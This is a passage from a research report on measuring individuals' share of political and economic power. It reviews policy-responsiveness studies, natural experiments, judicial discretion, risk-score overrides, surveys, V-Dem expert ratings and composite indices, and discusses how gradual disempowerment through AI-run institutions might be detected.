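|---|---|---|
| General public | 3.11 | 0.40 |
| Business groups | 2.37 | 0.36 |
| Mass-based groups | 1.11 | 0.35 |

The public's coefficient is larger than that of business, but the difference is within the margin of error. When Enns combined all the interest groups into one score, the coefficients, in log-odds, were 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for the groups. With interest groups at the midpoint of their scale, a proposal's predicted chance of adoption rises from about 12 percent at the lowest level of public support to 71 percent at the highest. With the public at its midpoint, the chance rises from about 13 percent when interest groups are most opposed to 68 percent when they are most favorable.

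This is the closest the literature comes to a direct comparison of individuals with organizations, and their estimated influence is about equal. The coefficients depend on the range of opinion in the data, and a proposal with extreme public support is not equivalent to one with extreme interest-group support, so the result does not mean that each holds half the power. Dahl's chameleon problem also remains, because interest groups may endorse only likely winners and the public may adopt the views of politicians it trusts.

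Both sides of the comparison leave out important actors. The 43 groups do not include most companies, or the government's own departments, which are organizations with their own aims. The public includes billionaires, but too few to affect a poll. Page and Gilens suspected that much of the influence they attributed to the affluent belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires. Enns agrees that the very rich probably have undue influence, but found that the 90th percentile cannot be used as a proxy for them.

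### What the polls leave out

Polling data show more about agenda control than records of votes in Congress do, because a proposal that pollsters ask about, such as a rent limit, counts as having failed even if politicians never debate it. But pollsters mostly ask about matters already in the news. They rarely ask about accounting standards or the details of bank regulation, where companies may face little public attention. Estimates based on polls could therefore overstate the public's influence over policy as a whole.

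A poll can also miss disagreement about a policy's content. Gilens counted President George W. Bush's 2001 tax cut as a case in which the government gave all income groups what they wanted, because majorities at every income level supported it. Bartels, in *Muddled Majority*, doubts that this was much of a success for responsiveness. He cites Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, who argued that the size of the cut and the distribution of its benefits did not match what most Americans wanted. A yes-or-no question about a tax cut cannot detect such a mismatch.

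The method also takes people's preferences as given. Enns suggests that rich and poor may agree so often because they hear the same political messages, or because political debate obscures who would gain from a policy. If a few organizations persuaded everyone to want what those organizations wanted, which is the form of power Lukes described, measured responsiveness would be high and the society would appear democratic in a study of this kind.

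### Tracking responsiveness as governments use more AI

According to the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, a government will respond less to people as it needs their work and cooperation less. Repeated studies of responsiveness could test this by comparing what people wanted with what the government did, so they would not need a rule for attributing each decision. A department also could not improve its score by adding token human signatures.

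Repeating Gilens's study every few years would produce too few proposals to reliably detect a change in the public's influence. His sources produced only about 80 usable proposals a year, so four years would give about 320, and the standard error of the public's coefficient would rise from 0.40 in his study to about 0.94. A comparison of two such rounds would miss even a fall in the coefficient from 2.95 to zero about four times in ten. Researchers would need roughly 2,000 proposals in each round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall by half. In the United States, they could reach that number with 40 proposals from each of the 50 states.

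Drawing the proposals at random from bills, draft regulations, petitions and suggestions from ordinary people would bring in subjects that pollsters now ignore. Researchers should record the positions of interest groups before the decision, so that knowing the result cannot affect how they classify a group. Waiting four years for outcomes delays warnings, so they could publish provisional results after one or two.

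A fall in responsiveness could have causes other than AI. If the parties become more hostile and pass fewer laws, for example, even popular proposals will fail. Comparing governments that rely on AI to different degrees would help to separate the causes. The model would be

log-odds of adoption = *a* + *b* · public + *c* · organizations + *d* · AI + *e* · (public × AI)

where "AI" is how much a state or department relies on AI systems in its decisions. A negative *e* would mean that public support counts for less where AI does more. This would still not prove that AI was responsible, because governments that already paid little attention to the public might be the first to automate. Data from before each government adopted AI would show whether the difference existed earlier.

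Coincidental representation could hide a loss of influence. If a planning department followed an AI system's recommendations without consulting residents, but developers had trained the system on past decisions that residents liked, measured responsiveness would stay high until residents changed their minds. Researchers should therefore include many proposals on which the public disagrees with the AI system's recommendations, and check whether policy changes when public opinion does. They would need access to the recommendations, which few governments publish. They should also ask the same people about the same proposals over several years, and record how much of those people's information came from AI systems, in case opinion is moving toward policy rather than policy toward opinion.

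## Natural experiments on voters, leaders and officials

Natural experiments can separate influence from coincidental agreement, which opinion polls rarely can. In a natural experiment, an event such as a heart attack or an equipment shortage adds, removes or replaces a participant for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Researchers then compare what happens with and without that participant, as in Dahl's *M*.

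### Voters who gained an effective ballot

Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. This was hard for the 23 percent of adults who could not read or write a simple note. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, Fujiwara (2015) studied the effects of replacing paper ballots with electronic machines. The machines had a keypad like a telephone's, displayed the chosen candidate's photograph, and warned voters who typed a number that matched no candidate.

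The electoral authority did not have enough machines for every municipality in 1998, so it gave them to those with more than 40,500 registered voters. Municipalities just above and just below that line had similar incomes and schooling, so a jump at the line almost certainly came from the machines. In elections for state legislatures, the share of votes that were valid jumped from about 78 to 90 percent. No jump appeared in 1994, when every municipality used paper, or in 2002, when every municipality used machines. The gain was about 15 percentage points where illiteracy was high and 9 points where it was lower, which suggests that most of the newly counted voters had little schooling.

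State governments then spent more on health care, which matters most to poorer Brazilians because richer ones often use private doctors. Health spending rose first in the states where most voters got voting machines in 1998, and later in those where most got them in 2002. Fujiwara estimates that counting the votes of roughly another tenth of the electorate raised state health spending by 34 percent over eight years. Low-weight births fell by half a percentage point, or about 7 percent, among less educated mothers, with no such improvement among more educated mothers.

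American women's suffrage was a much larger extension of the vote. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, by Grant Miller (2008), links suffrage laws to immediate changes in how legislators voted and to sudden increases in local public health spending. The money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 deaths a year. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) cite earlier estimates that after women gained the vote, voting among adults rose by 40 percent and health spending by 36 percent.

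States did not adopt women's suffrage at random, and a state that was already turning toward public health might have passed both suffrage and health reforms. The Nineteenth Amendment reduces this problem because in 1920 it imposed women's suffrage on states that had refused it. *Municipal Housekeeping* attributes up to a third of the rise in public school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the amendment. White schools in the South gained far more than Black schools, apparently because most Black southerners still could not vote.

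These studies are the best evidence that ordinary people's votes can change policy. But they measure the power of voters as a group, because a single extra ballot almost never decides an election. They also do not show whether the influence new voters gained came from other voters or from organizations.

Franchise extensions are too rare for researchers to use them to track gradual changes in voters' influence. If an AI system began to draft state health budgets and gave less weight to what voters wanted, nobody could measure the loss of influence this way until another large group gained the vote. Smaller changes, such as automatic voter registration, happen more often, so researchers could compare their effects on spending in states that rely on AI to different degrees.

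### Deaths of national leaders

Elections tend to remove leaders when the economy is weak, so a change in growth after an election may have begun before it. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office. They excluded assassinations, which may have political causes, and compared economic growth in the five years before and after each of 57 deaths from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000.

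Mozambique's economy, for example, shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after his death. But across countries, growth did not rise or fall on average, because some lost good leaders and others lost bad ones. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed by unusually large amounts in either direction.

They calculated *J*, the variance of the changes around deaths divided by the variance that ordinary fluctuations would produce. If leaders made no difference, *J* would be about 1. It was 1.312. If successive leaders are no more alike than any two leaders, the effect of leader quality is

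θ = σ √((*J* − 1) / *T*)

where σ is the normal year-to-year variation in growth (6 percentage points) and *T* is the number of years on each side of the death. This gives 6 × √(0.312/5), or about 1.5. A leader who is one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. If successive leaders tend to resemble each other, the true effect is larger.

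For autocrats *J* was 1.621, and the effect was 2.1 points. It was strongest where no political parties or legislature limited the ruler. Jones and Olken detected no effect for democratic leaders, but their sample of 22 was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested many more leaders by a different method. They measured how much of the variation in growth coincided with changes of leader, then shuffled the order of each country's leaders 1,000 times without changing the length of any term. Only three shuffles accounted for as much of the variation as the real order did. Leaders accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries, and the implied effect of a better leader was again about 1.5 points. The same test gave very different results for other offices.

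| Office | Effect detected | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders, autocracies | Growth (borderline) | |
| National leaders, countries that changed system | Growth | |
| National leaders, democracies | | Growth |
| US governors | Revenue, federal aid, property crime | Income, employment, spending, violent crime |
| US mayors | | Income, employment, city jobs and pay, crime |
| Chief executives of large US companies | Cash holdings | Profitability, investment and six other outcomes |

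Researchers still disagree about whether leaders have larger effects in autocracies than in democracies. According to Berry and Fowler, William Easterly and Steven Pennings used a different method and found that leaders' effects were at least as large in democracies.

The test measures differences between the people who reach office, so it can find no effect even for a powerful office if its holders all use their power alike. Berry and Fowler point out that democracies may select leaders of more even quality. A president might be able to wreck the economy, but if voters never elect anyone who would do so, changes of president will not affect growth.

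### Chief executives and chance

Share prices quickly show what investors think a chief executive is worth. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) found that many chief executives' deaths sharply raise or lower their companies' share prices. The deaths of old chief executives tend to raise the price. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary of the paper, these price changes contradict the idea that a company can quickly hire a similar replacement with little effect.

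Share price reactions to the unexpected deaths of CEOs have also grown. *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, 2017) studied such deaths from 1950 to 2009. The average size of the price movement, from four days before the death to two days after, rose from 2.8 percent in 1950–69 to 7 percent in 1990–2009, according to Lehigh University's *Sudden CEO Deaths Rock the Stock Market, Now More Than Ever*. This is evidence of how much shareholders believe CEOs matter, and those beliefs may be wrong.

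Profits are a more direct test. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010) identified 1,015 deaths of chief executives in Danish companies, most of them private. Operating return on assets fell by 1.7 percentage points after a chief executive's death and by 0.7 points after a death in the chief executive's close family. Deaths of board members had no robust effect. A 2020 paper by the same economists, also called *Do CEOs Matter?*, used hospital stays instead. It found that a chief executive's illness affected profits and investment, while other senior executives' illnesses had no similar effects. In Peru, *CEO deaths and credit relationships* (Natividad, 2025) found that companies whose chief executive died sold less, borrowed less and were more likely to close.

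However, studies of deaths and hospital stays compare a company that has its leader with one disrupted by grief or the lack of a leader. Under the removal rule, the question is whether another person in the same job would have decided differently. In Denmark the drop in profitability disappeared after about three years, as one would expect if much of it came from disruption. Jones and Olken guarded against this by leaving out the year of the death and, in further tests, the next year or two.

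Management researchers usually calculate a "CEO effect" instead of studying deaths. This is the share of the variation in companies' profits that coincides with who is in charge, and typical estimates are near 15 percent. Markus Fitza argued in 2014 that most of this is chance. When he replaced real profits with random numbers, chief executives still seemed to explain 13.3 percent of the variation, compared with 17.7 percent for the real profits.

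Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise with 3,627 chief executives of 1,399 companies. Their figures make it easy to see where the false effect comes from. A model that already includes an average for each company needs 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 extra numbers to give each chief executive a separate average. With 20,348 yearly observations, those extra numbers will fit about

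2,228 / 20,348 = 11 percent

of pure noise, which is exactly the effect Quigley and Graffin found in random data. They then used two methods that correct for it.

| Method | CEO effect, real profits | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza, uncorrected | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, uncorrected | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, adjusted for the extra numbers | 13.0% | 0.0% |
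| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that the effect is still mostly chance under more realistic assumptions about luck. These tests used random numbers that were independent from year to year, but real luck persists. If oil prices stay high for four years, whoever runs an oil company in those years will look talented, and neither correction removes that advantage.

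Berry and Fowler's shuffling does allow for lasting luck, and they found a clear effect for only one of nine outcomes. The same method easily detected the influence of sports coaches, so it can detect leaders' effects. Their result supports Fitza's position on how far a change of chief executive explains companies' ordinary ups and downs. The evidence from deaths can also be right, because a few executives can matter a great deal to their own companies without explaining much of the variation across hundreds of companies. *CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025), which covers every company in Hungary, uses a similar safeguard by comparing real changes of chief executive with invented ones at companies whose leadership stayed the same. It also separates strategic decisions, which owners control, from the chief executive's operational ones.

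### Judges and caseworkers

National leaders die in office too rarely to provide regular data, but courts and agencies replace one decision-maker with another every day. Many assign cases by rotation or lottery, so each judge or caseworker gets a similar mix. If their decisions differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the officials.

Suppose five officers at a benefits agency are each randomly assigned 1,000 applications, and their approval rates are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent. An applicant assigned to the most generous officer instead of the strictest has a 40-point better chance of approval, so *M* is 0.4. The average difference across all pairs of officers is 20 points.

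The gap between two officers' approval rates is only the minimum share of applications on which they disagree. If the most generous officer would approve everyone the strictest one approves, they disagree on 40 percent of applications. If they have different ideas about who deserves help, they could disagree on up to 80 percent. Two officers who both approve 60 percent of applications could also disagree on up to 80 percent, so a spread of zero does not mean that officers have no discretion.

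Small caseloads cause the same problem as chief executives' short terms. If five officers with identical standards decided only 25 applications each, their highest and lowest approval rates would typically differ by more than 20 percentage points by chance alone.

Real gaps between officials can be wider than the one in the example. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 percent. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2017 that the chance of winning a typical appeal for disability benefits could vary by as much as 46 percentage points between judges. Examiners decide these claims before any appeal, and Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) estimated that for 23 percent of applicants, the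 decision depended on which examiner they got.

This discretion is power that officers hold inside an organization, and applicants have no more say under a generous officer than under a strict one.

### Risk scores and overrides

A risk score is a number that estimates, for example, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. If a system recommends approval or refusal and officials may override it, the override rate limits how much their approval rates can differ. If two officers with similar cases override the system in fractions *o*₁ and *o*₂ of them, their approval rates can differ by at most *o*₁ + *o*₂. If each of the five benefits officers overrode a shared system in 10 percent of cases, the gap between their highest and lowest approval rates would shrink from 40 percentage points to at most 20.

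American judges have overridden risk scores often enough to keep much of their discretion. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without a money payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly and that judges drifted back toward their old habits. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges in counties with more white residents followed the new default more closely than other judges did, so the score added a new difference between Kentucky's courts.

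Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large American court system where judges could override an algorithm's score. They concluded that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they made good use of information that the algorithm lacked.

From 2014, Poland's job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. The digital rights group Panoptykon reported that clerks changed the result in only 0.58 percent of cases. At that rate, two clerks with similar clients could differ by little more than one percentage point in the share they put in any group, unless they also influenced the answers entered into the software.

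For a time, child-welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed staff some wrongly calculated scores for reports of child abuse or neglect. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, so they were evidently still using their own judgment rather than simply accepting what it recommended. The errors occurred in real cases, unlike those that researchers can plant deliberately in laboratory studies.

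### The spread as an indicator of automation

If one system decides every case and nobody overrides it, the spread in approval rates between officials falls to zero. Adding a token human signature doesn't raise it, since clerks who always follow a model's recommendation will all have the same approval rate. The indicator is easy to calculate because agencies already record who handled each case, and many of these records predate AI.

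The spread also falls when an agency tightens its rules for good reasons, such as treating similar people alike. Differences between US federal judges shrank and then grew after two rule changes that did not involve AI. In 1987 the United States introduced guidelines that set a range of sentences for each federal crime. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) found that the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17 percent to 11 percent. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and Crystal Yang (2015) found that differences between judges then roughly doubled.

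Tighter rules and automation both move power from the people who decide cases to whoever sets the standard. Suppose the benefits agency replaces its five officers with a model that approves 60 percent of the 5,000 applications, as the officers did. If a manager then changes the cutoff so that the model approves 50 percent, 500 people lose their benefits. Replacing the average officer with the strictest one would have taken benefits from only 200. The manager can change more outcomes than any officer could, even though the spread between officers is now zero.

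A software change may also have affected whom American immigration officials released. Reuters reported in 2018 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had altered its risk software so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. According to the New York Civil Liberties Union, the share of low-risk people whom the agency's New York office released fell from about 47 percent to 3 percent. The government had also adopted a stricter detention policy, which may have caused the drop, with the software only a means of carrying out that policy.

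An agency could test whether automation or tighter rules narrowed the spread between officials by having staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output. If the spread is 35 points in that sample and 5 points in all other cases, the system accounts for most of the narrowing. If it is about 5 points in both, the rules or training have made officials more alike. The agency should also publish who can change the model or the rules, because the spread gives no information about them.

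### One seat at a time

These results have no common unit, so they cannot be added up to give the share of power that individuals hold in a society. The studies also cover only positions that changed hands for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

Adding up the effects from separate studies would fail even within a single agency, because each study changes one position and leaves the others as they were. If a model replaces one of five benefits officers, an applicant it wrongly refuses may apply again and reach one of the other four. A study of that replacement might find little harm, but if the same model replaces all five, the applicant will get the same wrong answer every time.

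## Surveys, expert ratings and composite indices

Surveys and expert ratings, unlike natural experiments, can cover a whole country every year. Researchers ask people how much influence they have, or ask specialists how evenly power is distributed in a society. Composite indices combine several such measures into one number.

### Having a say in government

In 2025 the OECD surveyed adults in 33 member countries, not including the United States. Most people answered online between September and November (OECD, *Drivers of trust over time*, 2026). The survey asked how far the political system "allows people like you to have a say in what the government does", on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) counts answers of 6 or more as confident. On average, 31 percent were confident that they had a say and 52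 percent were not. Switzerland, which holds several national referendums in most years, was the only country where more than half (65 percent) were confident.

Across the OECD, 68 percent of respondents believed that voting by people like them had a moderate or significant influence on the government, compared with 39 percent for public consultations and 35 percent for contacting a politician. When asked what stops people like them from having a say, 40 percent said that elected officials do not care what they want, and 21 percent cited a lack of time.

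In the 19 countries with data for all three rounds, the share of people who felt they had a say hardly changed, at 31 percent in 2021 and 2023 and 32 percent in 2025, according to the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026).

The longest American series comes from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that has asked since 1952 whether people agree that "people like me don't have any say about what the government does". About three in ten agreed in the 1950s and about four in ten in the 1970s. In 1988 the researchers added a neutral option, which some people chose instead of agreeing or disagreeing, so later answers are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

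The OECD also asked two questions that allow a comparison of individuals with organizations. Its *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust* (2026) reports that 39 percent of people thought the government would probably change a policy if more than half the population opposed it, and 41 percent thought it would probably agree to a corporation's demand for a policy that could harm society. People were thus about as likely to expect the government to yield to one corporation as to a majority of citizens. The comparison is loose, because people may have imagined an obscure rule in one case and a famous law in the other.

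### Control over one's life and over AI

In the World Values Survey, which academics have run in dozens of countries since 1981, people rate from 1 to 10 how much free choice and control they have over the way their lives turn out. The average across countries is about 7. In 2008 Ronald Inglehart and colleagues reported that average ratings had risen since 1981 in most countries with enough data.

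This question mainly concerns private life, so the answers are useful evidence of people's freedom but poor evidence of their power over society. For example, a woman who can choose her job, husband and home may answer 9 even if she has no influence over the laws she lives under.

Polls about AI also tend not to measure people's power over society. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts found that 55 percent of the adults and 57 percent of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. That could mean turning off a chatbot or having a say in how a hospital uses AI to select patients, but only the second affects many people. An OECD survey found that 42 percent of people expected their government to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately, but people can expect this without having any influence over the regulation.

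### Felt and actual power

People can feel more powerful than they are. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Those who had chosen their own ticket later asked an average of $8.67 for it, while those who had been handed one asked $1.96, although choosing did not change the odds.

Similarly, 38 percent of people who supported a governing party told the OECD that they had a say in politics, compared with 25 percent of everyone else. People in both groups had one vote each, so the government's supporters may only be reporting that they get the policies they want.

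People can also feel less powerful than they are. In the American data on policy responsiveness, the public as a whole seemed to have about as much influence as organized interest groups, yet many Americans report having no say at all. This is partly because the phrase "people like you" in survey questions is ambiguous. A nurse should answer that she has almost no say if she thinks of her own ballot, but could reasonably answer that she has a lot if she thinks of all the country's nurses.

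People's ratings of their own political power also depend on their expectations. In 2004 Gary King and colleagues compared surveys in which people in China and Mexico rated their own say in government. Chinese respondents rated theirs higher, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for 71 years. The researchers also asked respondents to rate short descriptions of invented people, known as anchoring vignettes. In one, a man without clean water cannot vote, believes nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. More than 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. Relative to the invented people, Mexican respondents rated their own say higher than Chinese respondents did.

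For the same reason, a survey could miss a gradual loss of influence to AI. Suppose a city gives its residents a chatbot that answers every complaint politely within seconds, while another model drafts the city budget without using the complaints. Residents may feel that the city listens to them more than before. If their influence shrinks over twenty years, they may also come to expect less and so keep giving the same answer on the 0-to-10 scale.

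More specific questions would help surveys measure power. *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, a World Bank paper (Alsop and Heinsohn, 2005), distinguishes between whether people have a choice, whether they use it and whether they achieve what they chose. A survey could ask tenants whether they can appeal an eviction, whether they have appealed one and whether they kept their home. Researchers can check these answers against court files, but a successful appeal does not prove the tenant had influence, since the landlord might have dropped the case anyway.

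### How experts rate the distribution of power

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, surveys experts instead of the public. The project aims for at least five experts per question for each country and year, three of them nationals or permanent residents (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *V-Dem Methodology v16*). Its main series go back to 1900.

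V-Dem asks experts, "Is political power distributed according to social groups?" They choose among five descriptions, from a monopoly held by one minority group to roughly equal power for all. V-Dem's definition of a social group covers caste, ethnicity, language, race, region and religion (Our World in Data, *Equality of political power across social groups*, 2025), but not class, which has a separate question.

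Experts may agree about a country but apply the scale differently. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model that treats each rating as an imperfect measure of an underlying level and estimates where each expert sets the cutoffs between categories. For example, if the level ran from 0 to 100, a strict expert might move up a category at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a generous one at 10, 30, 50 and 70.

| | Level | Strict expert | Generous expert |
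|---|---|---|---|
| Invented country in a vignette | 75 | 3 | 4 |
| Real country | unknown | 2 | 3 |

The generous expert rates the same facts in the vignette one category higher than the strict expert does. For the real country, the strict expert's 2 means a level between 40 and 60, and the generous expert's 3 means one between 50 and 70. Both ratings fit a level between 50 and 60, so the two experts do not really disagree. V-Dem also has hundreds of experts who rate more than one country, which links the scales of different countries. The model gives less weight to unreliable experts and produces a wider margin of error where experts still disagree.

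The question is still unsuitable for comparing individuals with organizations. If every ethnic group lost half its influence to companies that act through AI, power would be distributed among the groups as evenly as before, and an expert who followed the wording would give the same rating. V-Dem's measure of participation has a different problem. It combines direct votes, local and regional elections, and people's involvement in civil society organizations. A country where strong unions and associations speak for passive members could therefore score well, even though, in Coleman's view, those members would have lost power.

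### The 2026 results

V-Dem's best-known results concern liberal democracy, which combines fair elections and free expression with limits on the government's power. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the world has become less democratic, but how far back it has gone depends on what the report averages over.

| Average over | Peak score | Fall from peak to 2025 | 2025 level comparable to |
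|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 0.41 (2012) | 10% | 1995 |
| People | 0.39 (2003) | 30% | 1978 |
| Economic output | 0.60 (2000) | over 36% | lowest in over 50 years |

A fourth average, weighted by land area, puts the world back at its 1989 level. All four use the same ratings. The average over people is the natural choice for a study of individuals, but it depends heavily on how a few large countries are rated. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated 2026) notes that V-Dem's data make India, with its 1.4 billion people, an autocracy, while the Lexical Index still classifies it as a democracy.

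### Are the experts too pessimistic?

Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at indicators that need less judgment than expert ratings, such as how well governing parties do in elections, and found little evidence that democracy had declined globally over the previous decade. They suggest that experts who keep hearing that democracy is in trouble may rate their own countries lower. They also consider that leaders may now undermine democracy in subtler ways, which election results might not reveal.

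*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the charge on 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those working in 2024. Several of the researchers belong to V-Dem. Eighty-eight percent of the experts thought global democracy had declined over the past decade. The researchers randomly chose about half to answer a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), this group's ratings averaged 0.31 and the others' averaged 0.35, a difference that chance could explain.

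The same reminder did make experts gloomier about restaurants. Those who answered the global question first rated the trend in their country's restaurant quality at 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts keep their judgments of democracy separate from their general mood. But the margin of error for the effect on democracy ratings runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so the reminder could have lowered those ratings as much as it lowered the restaurant ratings. The test is also weak because most of the experts already believed what they were being reminded of.

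The experts' actual ratings provide further evidence. Those who were gloomier about the world had recorded larger declines in their own countries. Marquardt and colleagues call this relationship small, which it is compared with the full scale, but the average decline is small too. The experts' average view of the global trend was 0.18, where 0.5 means no change, and each additional point went with a change in ratings that was 0.09 higher. Experts with a neutral view would therefore have recorded changes that were higher by about

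0.09 × (0.5 − 0.18) ≈ 0.03

which is as large as the average decline that these experts recorded on the questions behind the liberal democracy index. If the whole relationship were bias, it could account for that entire average decline. It probably is not all bias, because experts who see things getting worse at home may conclude that the world is getting worse.

Evidence on expert pessimism from the United States is mixed. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* finds that political scientists' forecasts about American democracy were too pessimistic, and that more pessimistic experts also rated it lower. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that experts who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than others in the same surveys.

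Pessimism among experts could therefore still explain slight declines averaged over many countries. It is a poor explanation for large declines, such as the United States losing a third of its score for legislative limits on the executive in 2025. A slow loss of influence to AI would probably cause slight declines at first, and expert ratings measure those least reliably.

### AI systems as raters

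Language models could replace some of the experts. Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two models answer 53 V-Dem questions about 171 countries for less than €150. GPT-4o rated about 80 percent of countries lower than the experts had, and Llama-3.1 rated 97 percent higher. Averaging the two models removed most of the difference, but only because their errors were in opposite directions. Both models are now old, and newer ones may agree with experts more closely. Anyone who switched models partway through a series would still have to check that the switch had not created a false trend.

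Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose a smaller role for the model. V-Dem's experts do not record the facts behind their scores, so the model would collect facts with references, and the experts would verify and rank them. That would make the scores easier to check. It would also let the model influence the experts through the facts it selected, and they might not notice what it had left out.

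### Vanhanen's Index of Power Resources

The Finnish political scientist Tatu Vanhanen tried to measure how widely societies spread the resources that give people power. He believed that democracy arises where no group can monopolize them. The dataset published by Vanhanen, in *Democratization and Power Resources 1850-2000*, uses six percentages:

- the urban share of the population
- the share of the population outside agriculture
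- the number of university and college students, relative to a fixed maximum
- the share of adults who can read
- the share of farmland that belongs to family farms
- the decentralization of economic resources outside agriculture, which he estimated from the 1970s onward

The average of the first two is the index of occupational diversification, *O*. The average of the next two is the index of knowledge distribution, *K*. For economic resources, *E*, Vanhanen weighted the family-farm share by the agricultural share of the population and the decentralization estimate by the rest. The Index of Power Resources is then

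IPR = *O* × *K* × *E* / 10,000

In an invented country, 80 percent of people live in cities and 90 percent live outside agriculture, so *O* is 85. The student figure is 60 percent and everyone can read, so *K* is 80. Family farms hold half the farmland, and decentralization elsewhere is 60 percent, so

*E* = 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 60 = 59

The index is 85 × 80 × 59 / 10,000, or about 40. If a few owners took over most of industry and decentralization fell from 60 to 5 percent, *E* would drop to 9.5 and the index to 6.5, a fall of 84 percent. The plain average of the six percentages, which Vanhanen also published, would fall only from 73 to 64.

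Multiplication reflects the idea that each kind of resource is necessary. Schools and cities do not make people powerful if one party or family owns everything. The objection is that resources can partly replace one another. For example, educated workers with no property can organize a strike, but the index would give them almost no power when *E* is close to zero.

The literacy and city-life components reflect economic development as much as dispersed power. *O* rises when farmers who own their land move to a city to work for one huge company, even though they have given up their independence. The decentralization figure is the most relevant to this report's subject, but it depends on Vanhanen's own estimates.

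The student figure shows how a change of definition can create a false trend. To score 100 percent, a country needed 1,000 students per 100,000 people before 1988 and 5,000 from 1988 on. In a fully literate country that stayed at 1,000, the student score would fall from 100 to 20, *K* from 100 to 60, and the whole index by 40 percent.

### Combining several dimensions into one number

Adding scores instead of multiplying them can reverse a ranking. Suppose researchers score two societies from 0 to 1 on people's influence over government and over the economy. Society A scores 0.9 and 0.1, and society B scores 0.45 on both. Society A ranks higher by the arithmetic mean (the sum divided by two), with 0.5 against 0.45, but lower by the geometric mean (the square root of the product), with 0.3 against 0.45.

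| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.50 | (0.45 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.45 |
| Geometric mean | √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.30 | √(0.45 × 0.45) = 0.45 |

Society A ranks higher under the arithmetic mean, because its strong dimension makes up for its weak one, but lower under the geometric mean. The two results follow from different views on whether a vote can compensate people for having no economic power, so neither is a mistake.

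V-Dem uses a compromise. Its index of participatory democracy combines a score for elections, *E*, with one for participation, *H*:

*D* = 0.25 *E*^1.585 + 0.25 *H* + 0.5 *E*^1.585 *H*

The first two terms let a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on the other, while the third adds more for countries that do well on both. Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent so that a country with 0.5 for elections and 1 for participation would score 0.5. The formula treats the two dimensions differently. A country with 0.9 for elections and 0.1 for participation scores 0.28, higher than the 0.25 of a country with 0.45 on both. With the 0.9 and 0.1 swapped, the country scores 0.24, lower than the balanced country.

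Coppedge and colleagues point out that the choice of formula makes little practical difference to their index of electoral democracy. Results from different formulas correlate at 0.94 to 0.99, because countries with clean elections usually also have a free press. An index of individuals' share of power could not rely on its components being similarly correlated, since individuals in the United States account for a large share of campaign funding but almost no lobbying.

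Multiplying also magnifies errors in low scores. If society A's score of 0.1 could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15, its arithmetic mean lies between 0.48 and 0.53, but its geometric mean lies between 0.21 and 0.37. The dimensions where people have the least power would then dominate the index, and for AI-mediated institutions those dimensions may also have the poorest data.

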